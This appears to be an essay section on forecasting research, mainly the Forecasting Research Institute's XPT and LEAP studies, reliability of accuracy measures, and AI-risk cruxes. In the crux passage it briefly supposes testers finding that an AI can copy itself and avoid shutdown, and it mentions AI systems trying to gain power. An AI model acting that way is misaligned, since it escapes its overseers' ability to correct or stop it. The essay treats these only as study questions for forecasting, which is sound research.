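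Better individual scores after a discussion don't guarantee a better combined forecast. Suppose ten people make independent errors with mean zero and variance 0.04. Their average forecast then has an expected squared error of 0.04/10 = 0.004. Now suppose discussion halves each person's expected squared error to 0.02, but half of that comes from a mistake everyone shares. The average forecast's expected squared error becomes 0.01 + 0.01/10 = 0.011, nearly three times as large as before. A study of teamwork should therefore report both the average member's score and the combined forecast's score. If researchers build combined forecasts from random draws of people, they should draw whole teams, because teammates' errors are no longer independent.

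### Contact outside the study

Putting the groups in separate teams can't prevent all contact between them. Many AI researchers publish their predictions, and newspapers report them. Superforecasters look for this sort of information when they research a question, and experts can look up the forecasts on Metaculus.

Superforecasters can read the experts' papers and blogs, so a comparison of the groups' private forecasts can measure only what experts know beyond what they have made public. If superforecasters match the experts after this reading, a ministry may not need to hire an expert to answer the forecasting question, though it would still need someone to write the papers and blogs.

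Groups can also influence each other in repeated panels, because participants can read the results of earlier waves. The LEAP paper came out between the panel's two surveys on AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters closed about half of their gap with experts over the same period. They may have moved because they had seen the experts' answers, or because they had noticed the same new AI systems as everyone else and had further to move. The published averages are compatible with both explanations.

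FRI could distinguish them in the next repeat by showing only a random half of each group the previous wave's results just before the question. If superforecasters who are shown the results move closer to the experts than those who aren't, published results help close the gap. Some people in the other half will have seen the results anyway, so the experiment would underestimate the effect. FRI could also ask everyone, after they answer, which other forecasts they remember seeing.

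Delaying publication until after the repeat would make an even cleaner test, but LEAP exists partly to inform policymakers, and a forecast for the end of 2026 isn't much use to them in 2027. FRI could instead hold back a few questions that it plans to repeat and publish the rest immediately.

### Sealed forecasts first, then random assignment

One design can compare the groups and also measure what they learn from each other:

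1. Everyone forecasts alone during the same few days. Nobody sees anyone else's answers, and nobody gets a bonus for persuasion. These sealed forecasts decide which group did better.
2. Everyone writes down their reasons. The organisers choose a random sample from each group, edit it to the same length, and remove names and job titles.
3. Within each group, the organisers randomly assign people to read no reasons, reasons from their own group, or reasons from the other group.
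4. A few days later, everyone forecasts again in private. Those who read nothing spend the same time reconsidering the question.

Once the questions resolve, the Brier scores might be:

| | Sealed forecast | Second forecast, no reasons | Second forecast, own group's reasons | Second forecast, other group's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| Generalists | 0.190 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.146 |

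Each effect is the difference between two of these scores:

| Effect | How to calculate it | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking again, plus a few days of news | Sealed minus no reasons | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Reading colleagues' reasons | No reasons minus own group's | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Reading the other group's reasons instead | Own group's minus other group's | 0.002 | 0.030 |

The experts lead by 0.040 on the sealed forecasts, but generalists who read the experts' reasons come within 0.004 of experts who read each other's. Without the sealed forecasts, the two groups would look almost equally skilled. The last row shows that reading experts' reasons improves generalists' forecasts by 0.030 more than reading other generalists' reasons does, so most of the gap closed because the experts passed on something useful.

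The third column matters because reading any second opinion might help. If the study compared only people who read expert reasons with people who read nothing, the generalists' gain would be 0.040, but a quarter of that would come from reading reasons of any kind.

XPT included the first step of this design but not the third. Everyone went through the same stages, so no comparison group skipped the discussion, and we can't tell how forecasts would have changed without it. Changes between June and October could have come from other people's arguments, AI news or tiredness.

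Reading reasons about one benchmark may also change someone's forecasts for similar benchmarks. Organisers should therefore assign the reading by topic. For example, one person might read the other group's reasons on all the benchmark questions and none of the employment questions. Organisers should also ask people not to discuss the questions until everyone has submitted their second forecasts.

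The experiment would produce some results before any question resolves. If generalists start at 10%, experts at 20%, and the generalists who read expert reasons move to 15%, they have closed half of the gap. Subtracting the movement of those who read nothing removes the effect of news. It would take longer to find out whether the move made them more accurate. With LEAP's 60 superforecasters, each of the three conditions would have only 20 people, which is enough for a fairly steady median. The precision of the accuracy comparison would depend mainly on the number of resolved questions, though fewer may be enough here than for comparing experts with superforecasters. If the medians in two conditions typically differ by five percentage points, MacKay's limit puts the luck in outcomes over 100 questions at no more than 0.005, so an effect of 0.030 would be easy to distinguish from luck.

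Edited reasons are a poor substitute for a conversation because readers can't question the writer. Organisers who want a debate can hold one after the second forecasts, when it can't affect either measurement. They could use the format that Morris and FRI proposed for future tournaments, in which each side has to show that it understands an argument before replying.

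## Whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy

Sealed forecasts can fairly show which group was more accurate on questions that resolved by 2027. But a government planning for the AI of the 2040s needs to know now whether the same group will be more accurate about that decade too. Since no one can check that yet, people often treat a good short-term record as a sign of good long-term judgement.

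### Accuracy, beliefs and leads

That step could rest on any of three claims:

- People who forecast the near future accurately also forecast the distant future accurately.
- People who forecast the near future accurately hold a particular belief about the distant future, such as that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity.
- A group that leads on near-term questions also leads on long-term ones.

One claim can be true while another is false. Suppose four people get these Brier scores:

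| | Short-term questions | Long-term questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expert B | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Superforecaster C | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Superforecaster D | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In both groups, the better short-term forecaster is also the better long-term one. Yet the experts lead by 0.06 on the short-term questions and trail by 0.06 on the long-term ones. This could happen if experts knew a lot about current AI systems but were all mistaken in the same way about where the technology was heading. If a researcher pooled all four people, short-term and long-term scores would have a correlation of −0.38, and short-term accuracy would appear to predict worse long-term accuracy.

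Suppose the best short-term forecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% and the worst put it at 10%. That is a reason to lean towards 1% only if short-term accuracy predicts accuracy on questions about extinction.

Finding no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs is also ambiguous. Suppose three forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions put a long-term risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, while three who were inaccurate put it at 0.01%, 2% and 30%. Both groups have a median of 2%, so forecasters' accuracy seems unrelated to the size of their estimates. But if the true risk is 2%, the accurate forecasters are all close to it and two of the inaccurate ones are far off. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of estimates at each level of accuracy, as well as the medians.

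### What XPT has measured so far

XPT has so far tested only whether short-term accuracy correlates with particular long-term beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI also compared the median risk estimates of each accuracy quartile. Accuracy was not consistently associated with any position on long-term risk, and FRI concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

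XPT is therefore not evidence that the best forecasters worry least about AI, or that the people who worry most forecast badly.

The choice of questions may explain much of this result. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Short-term questions on which worried and unworried people agree can't show which group forecasts better. FRI could repeat the analysis using only questions on which the two groups disagreed, as long as it picked them from the forecasts without looking at the outcomes.

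Mixing subjects could also hide a link. Someone who expected rapid progress in every technology would have scored well on the AI benchmarks but badly on green hydrogen and carbon capture, and so would have had an average score overall.

Calculating a separate correlation for the AI questions would avoid that problem but create another. AI progressed faster than most participants expected, so people who expected fast progress scored well, and those people may also tend to see more danger in AI. A positive correlation could then come from a single surprise that raised the scores of dozens of like-minded people at once.

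### How luck weakens a correlation

Luck makes the correlation between people's short-term and long-term scores weaker than the correlation between the underlying skills. Suppose each score is the corresponding skill plus some luck, and that this luck is unrelated to either skill or to the luck in the other score. Luck then increases the variance of each score but doesn't change their covariance.

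The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from skill. With reliabilities *r₁* and *r₂*, the variances of the scores are var(*x*)/*r₁* and var(*y*)/*r₂*. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r₁r₂*)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.15 = 0.19.

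A reliability of 0.3 isn't especially pessimistic for XPT. With the ratio of luck to skill assumed in the section on who takes part, 38 independent questions would have a reliability of 0.66. If correlated outcomes make them equivalent to only about 13 independent questions, the reliability is 0.39. The four AI outcomes alone, counted as 1.6 independent questions, would have a reliability of only 0.07.

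When researchers compare accuracy with beliefs, the second reliability is how consistently people would answer if asked again. XPT's participants hardly changed their minds in four months, so this reliability may be well above 0.5. If it is 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.26.

The small number of participants also adds uncertainty. With 169 people, the 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero is about ±0.15. If the two accuracy measures have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 about 72% of the time and one of 0.3 only about a third of the time. If FRI could use only the roughly 111 people who seem to have finished the tournament, the interval would widen to ±0.19, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 nearly half the time.

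Dividing ±0.15 by √0.15 corrects the interval for luck and gives ±0.39. On these assumptions, XPT's results make a strong link between accuracy and beliefs unlikely but are compatible with a moderate one in either direction. Even that interval is too narrow, because it allows for chance in who took part but not for the possibility that different outcomes would have made everyone with similar views more accurate.

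Splitting forecasters into quarters by score and comparing the groups doesn't avoid the problem. If short-term scores have a reliability of 0.3, only about half of the forecasters in the top quarter by score are also in the top quarter by skill. The rest are less skilled forecasters who were lucky.

Adding questions helps more than adding participants. On the same assumptions, sixty independent questions would have a reliability of 0.75 and raise the observed correlation from 0.19 to 0.31. Doubling the number of participants would narrow the interval to ±0.11 but leave the expected correlation at 0.19.

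FRI could also estimate the reliability instead of assuming it. It would split the resolved questions at random into two halves and correlate people's scores on one half with their scores on the other. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full set is 2*h*/(1 + *h*), so a correlation of 0.2 implies a reliability of 0.33. The estimate will be too high if one surprise affects questions in both halves.

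### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Other fields have not clearly answered this question, although people have published forecasts for decades ahead since at least the 1960s. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from them.

Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no measure of how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and organisers rarely planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful. It was also hard to tell whether a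 correct forecast had been difficult to make, because there was no simple rule to compare it with. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts but couldn't conclude much from that either.

In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were roughly as accurate about 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at 375 days. This is weak evidence that superforecasters' accuracy declines slowly over longer periods, but most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Also, only questions that stayed open for more than a year contribute to the 375-day figure, and those questions may differ from the rest.

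The best direct evidence comes from the forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders mentioned in the section on choosing questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Forecasters gave the chance that each of 21 candidates (mostly countries) would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. People counted as experts if they said that the subject was a large part of their career or that they had written about it. The Brier scores were:

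| | Years ahead | Forecasting no change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear weapons led at every time horizon, while experts on borders had no lead at any. So in both subjects, the five-year result was a good guide to which group, if either, would be ahead after 25 years.

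The experts were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators on the study, reports that the experts' area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Over 25 years, experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from non-experts. Experts also gave lower chances than non-experts to most of the countries that never built a bomb, though not to Iran, which experts put at 52% and non-experts at 46%.

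This is weaker evidence that expertise lasts than it appears. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in those years, and India and Pakistan both held their tests in 1998. The study scored forecasts made on several dates and for several time horizons, so those three countries produced ten "yes" outcomes among 126 scored questions. The main significance test treated all 126 as independent, so its p-value below 0.001 greatly overstates how sure we can be. Tetlock and colleagues say the result could be due to chance.

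The forecasting conditions were also poor. People spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, which led them to answer zero 65% of the time. Better conditions might have helped one group more than the other.

The 1997 forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Here the average forecasts came together as the distance grew:

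| | Within 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on nuclear weapons | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better scores. Their lead doesn't help us choose between the two groups' forecasts for the rest of the century, because those forecasts are nearly the same. The XPT's camps, by contrast, disagree about 2100 but hardly differed on the near future. A short-term record can settle a long-term dispute only if the two sides disagree about both the near and the distant future.

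The experts' lead on nuclear war also depended on there being no such war. Forecasters may score well on a rare disaster only because it hasn't happened yet. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

### Distance, or a different question?

Long-term questions usually differ from short-term ones in subject as well as date. Forecasters in a study might predict benchmark scores for next year and employment for 2040. If experts were more accurate than the other group about benchmarks but less accurate about employment, they might be bad at long-range forecasting, or they could just know more about benchmarks than about jobs.

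Asking about the same quantity at several dates removes that difference. LEAP does this for some questions. For example, it asked for the best LiveCodeBench Pro score in 2026 and in 2030. The results can still mislead, because AI may progress quickly up to 2027 and slowly afterwards. That would change which group did well even if how far ahead they were forecasting made no difference.

A panel that repeats its questions can separate the two explanations. Suppose experts lead generalists by 0.03 on forecasts made in 2026 for 2027, but the lead disappears on forecasts made in 2026 for 2030. The panel asks the 2030 question again in 2029:

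| Experts' lead on forecasts made in 2029 for 2030 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | Experts lose their lead when they forecast further ahead |
| None | Something about 2030 removed it, whatever the distance |

Both forecasts for 2030 are scored against the same outcome, so they differ only in how far ahead they were made and in the news since 2026 that the later one could use. LEAP's yearly repeats would allow this comparison.

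Questions that ask whether something will happen *by* a date need one more adjustment, because an event that happens early also counts at every later date. In the nuclear study, four of the five "yes" outcomes at 25 years had already happened by year ten, so the two scores were partly the same test. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only what was left to predict. A forecaster who gives a milestone 20% by 2027 and 50% by 2035 implies a chance of

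(0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 37.5%

that it will happen between 2028 and 2035 if it hasn't happened before. Researchers would score that 37.5% only on milestones still pending at the end of 2027.

Researchers should also compare each group with a simple rule at each forecast length. In the nuclear study, experts' Brier scores (lower is better) got worse as they forecast further ahead, from 0.02 to 0.05. But their forecasts became more useful when compared with a forecast of no change. The experts only matched that forecast at five years, when almost nothing had happened yet, but at 25 years their score was less than half as high.

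Forecasters who are accurate in the short term can still get long-term probabilities wrong through bad arithmetic. If a country has a 10% chance of getting nuclear weapons in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Someone who correctly says 10% for five years might say 20% for 25 years, which is about half the correct figure. When people in the nuclear study gave 10% or more for the first five years, their later forecasts mostly rose by less than this formula implies. Experts on nuclear weapons came closest to it. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, which few people expect of AI, so a low long-range forecast isn't always a mistake. If researchers ask for forecasts for several dates, they can see how each forecaster assumes the risk will change.

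### Predicting other forecasters instead of events

A government that has to act now cannot wait until 2050 to learn which forecasters were right, so researchers have tried to find quicker tests. In reciprocal scoring, described in the previous section, teams of skilled forecasters predict each other's median forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest adding such a prediction to every question that will take years to resolve. For example, a team would forecast an outcome for 2045 and also predict the other team's median forecast.

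The method rewards honest work only if each team expects the other to work honestly. Even without the secret agreements described earlier, if each team expects the other to answer 1% without thinking, both do best by doing the same. Organisers therefore also need rules that discourage lazy guesses.

Reciprocal scoring also requires skilled forecasters' median to be close to the truth, including on long-term questions, and nobody knows whether it is. If the true risk of some disaster is 10% and every skilled forecaster says 1%, anyone who predicts that the other team will say 10% gets a bad score. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't detect a mistake that all the good forecasters share, though it can penalise careless or eccentric answers.

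Karger and colleagues call this a "silver-standard" measure, as opposed to the gold standard of real outcomes. They would trust it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps predict real events. They cite their 2021 study as evidence that reciprocal scores correlate highly with real accuracy in the short run. A high short-run correlation is necessary but not sufficient for the method to be useful in the long run.

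Participants in the XPT predicted each other's views, but without the separate elite teams used in pure reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who predicted others' views well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This alone does not show that the lower estimates are more reliable.

Another explanation is that people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this assumption is most accurate for people with typical views. Suppose the median participant puts a risk at 1%. Someone who also says 1% and guesses that others agree is exactly right, while someone who says 20% and guesses 10% for the others is far off. The first person may have no special insight into people or AI. The most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, which fits this explanation.

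To test whether people with low estimates succeed only because their views are typical, FRI could ask everyone to predict the medians of the most worried and least worried participants separately. If people with low estimates also predict the worried group's median better than its own members do, typical views can't fully explain their success.

FRI could already run a more basic test by correlating XPT participants' scores for predicting other people's forecasts with their scores on the 38 resolved questions. The test matters because participants who predicted other people's forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk, but those who predicted events well didn't, so whose estimates to trust depends on the measure. If the correlation is close to zero even after correcting for luck, predicting other people's forecasts would be a poor substitute for predicting events. LEAP has the same weakness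 where it scores forecasts against the panel's own later votes, as with its question on rapid progress.

### Questions chosen because they would change minds

Researchers can also look for near-term questions whose answers would change people's views about the distant future. The follow-up study with 22 participants tried this in April and May 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. The groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. By the end, the worried group's median had fallen to 20%, while the sceptics' median was 0.12%, barely changed from the start.

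Participants proposed "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers were expected to change their long-term estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expects the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 (about 5%).

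That is a small effect for one of the best questions they could find, and probability theory helps explain why. If someone's beliefs are consistent, their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Here is an invented pair of opponents:

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
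| Risk estimate now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that testers find dangerous abilities | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk estimate if they do | 32% | 5.5% | 26.5 points |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 8% | 0.5% | 7.5 points |

The worried person's average is 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 8% = 20%, and the sceptic's is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. This 19-point gap will shrink on average to 9.4 points if the sceptic's 10% is the right chance that testers find dangerous abilities, and to 17 points if the worried person's 50% is right.

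If the two sides agreed about what testers would find, neither could expect the answer to narrow the gap between them in percentage points. Each side's average future estimate would equal today's, so the average gap would be at least as large as it is now. A useful crux must therefore be a question on which the two sides already disagree. This is a serious problem for AI risk, because the most and least worried people in XPT agreed about much of the near future.

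The 22 participants' views of the more distant future may explain why cruxes were hard to find. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and how soon, so forecasts for 2030 can test little of it.

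Whether a benchmark record helps in judging AI risk also depends on the topics of its questions. Participants found that progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, both popular forecasting topics, would change their views little. Questions that would persuade one group often wouldn't persuade the other. The worried group cared most about AI safety research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually tried to gain power.

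Several weaker cruxes together might close more of the gap than one strong crux. If ten unrelated questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. If all ten depended on the same development, they would close little more than 5%. FRI didn't ask how the answers were related, so it can't say which case is closer to the truth.

Using cruxes also assumes that people know how they would change their minds. Someone may say that a dangerous test result would raise her estimate to 32%, then find reasons to dismiss the result when it comes. People may also change their minds for reasons that weren't on the list of cruxes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after the release of GPT-4. Once the questions have resolved, FRI can check the predicted changes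 by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and comparing these with what they said in 2023.

Even if everyone updates as they said they would, a crux measures what would persuade people, not whether they would be right to be persuaded. If a test that was a poor indicator of danger found nothing, and both sides lowered their estimates as a result, they would agree more without knowing any more about the danger.

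### What XPT's 2030 questions can show

XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. That will allow the tournament's first test of whether people who were accurate up to 2025 were also accurate over eight years. Everyone made both sets of forecasts in 2022, so the short-term results couldn't have influenced the longer-term forecasts.

Superforecasters came closer than experts on green hydrogen and carbon capture for 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute will also score forecasts of both for 2030. If the experts are closer in 2030, their mistake for 2024 may have been about timing, and the superforecasters' early lead will have been a poor guide to later accuracy, even on the same subjects.

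The AI questions will be harder to interpret. They include spending on computer research, the software industry's share of the American economy and the share of people in rich countries who are in work or looking for it. These figures reflect AI's wider effects more than the benchmark questions did, but many other things affect them too. The question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists could also have too much influence. Experts will gain 0.152 on the Brier score if he does, and superforecasters will gain 0.008 if he doesn't.

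Whether a group's lead lasts will remain especially uncertain, because adding participants gives no new examples of a lead. XPT covers four main fields (AI, climate, biological risks and nuclear risks), so it can provide at most four examples per pair of dates. Suppose the group that led in 2025 also led in 2030 in all four fields. If early leads had no connection with later ones, this would happen one time in 16, so the result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level.

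The 2030 results also can't show who is right about extinction by 2100. They could show whether people who forecast accurately over eight years give higher or lower estimates than others, which would be more relevant than the same finding over three years. But applying that finding to 2100 would still require assuming that the same skill applies. Nobody will be able to score the forecasts if extinction happens. If humanity survives, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI will have a better Brier score than the experts' 3% by less than 0.001, even if 3% was the better estimate.

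FRI says it is an open question how much the 2030 results should change anyone's view of 2100. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools commit in advance to how much particular findings would change their views. Before the results arrive, FRI could ask each XPT participant what their estimate for 2100 would be if experts clearly won on the 2030 AI questions, if superforecasters did, or if neither did. Participants could also answer that none of these results would change their estimate.
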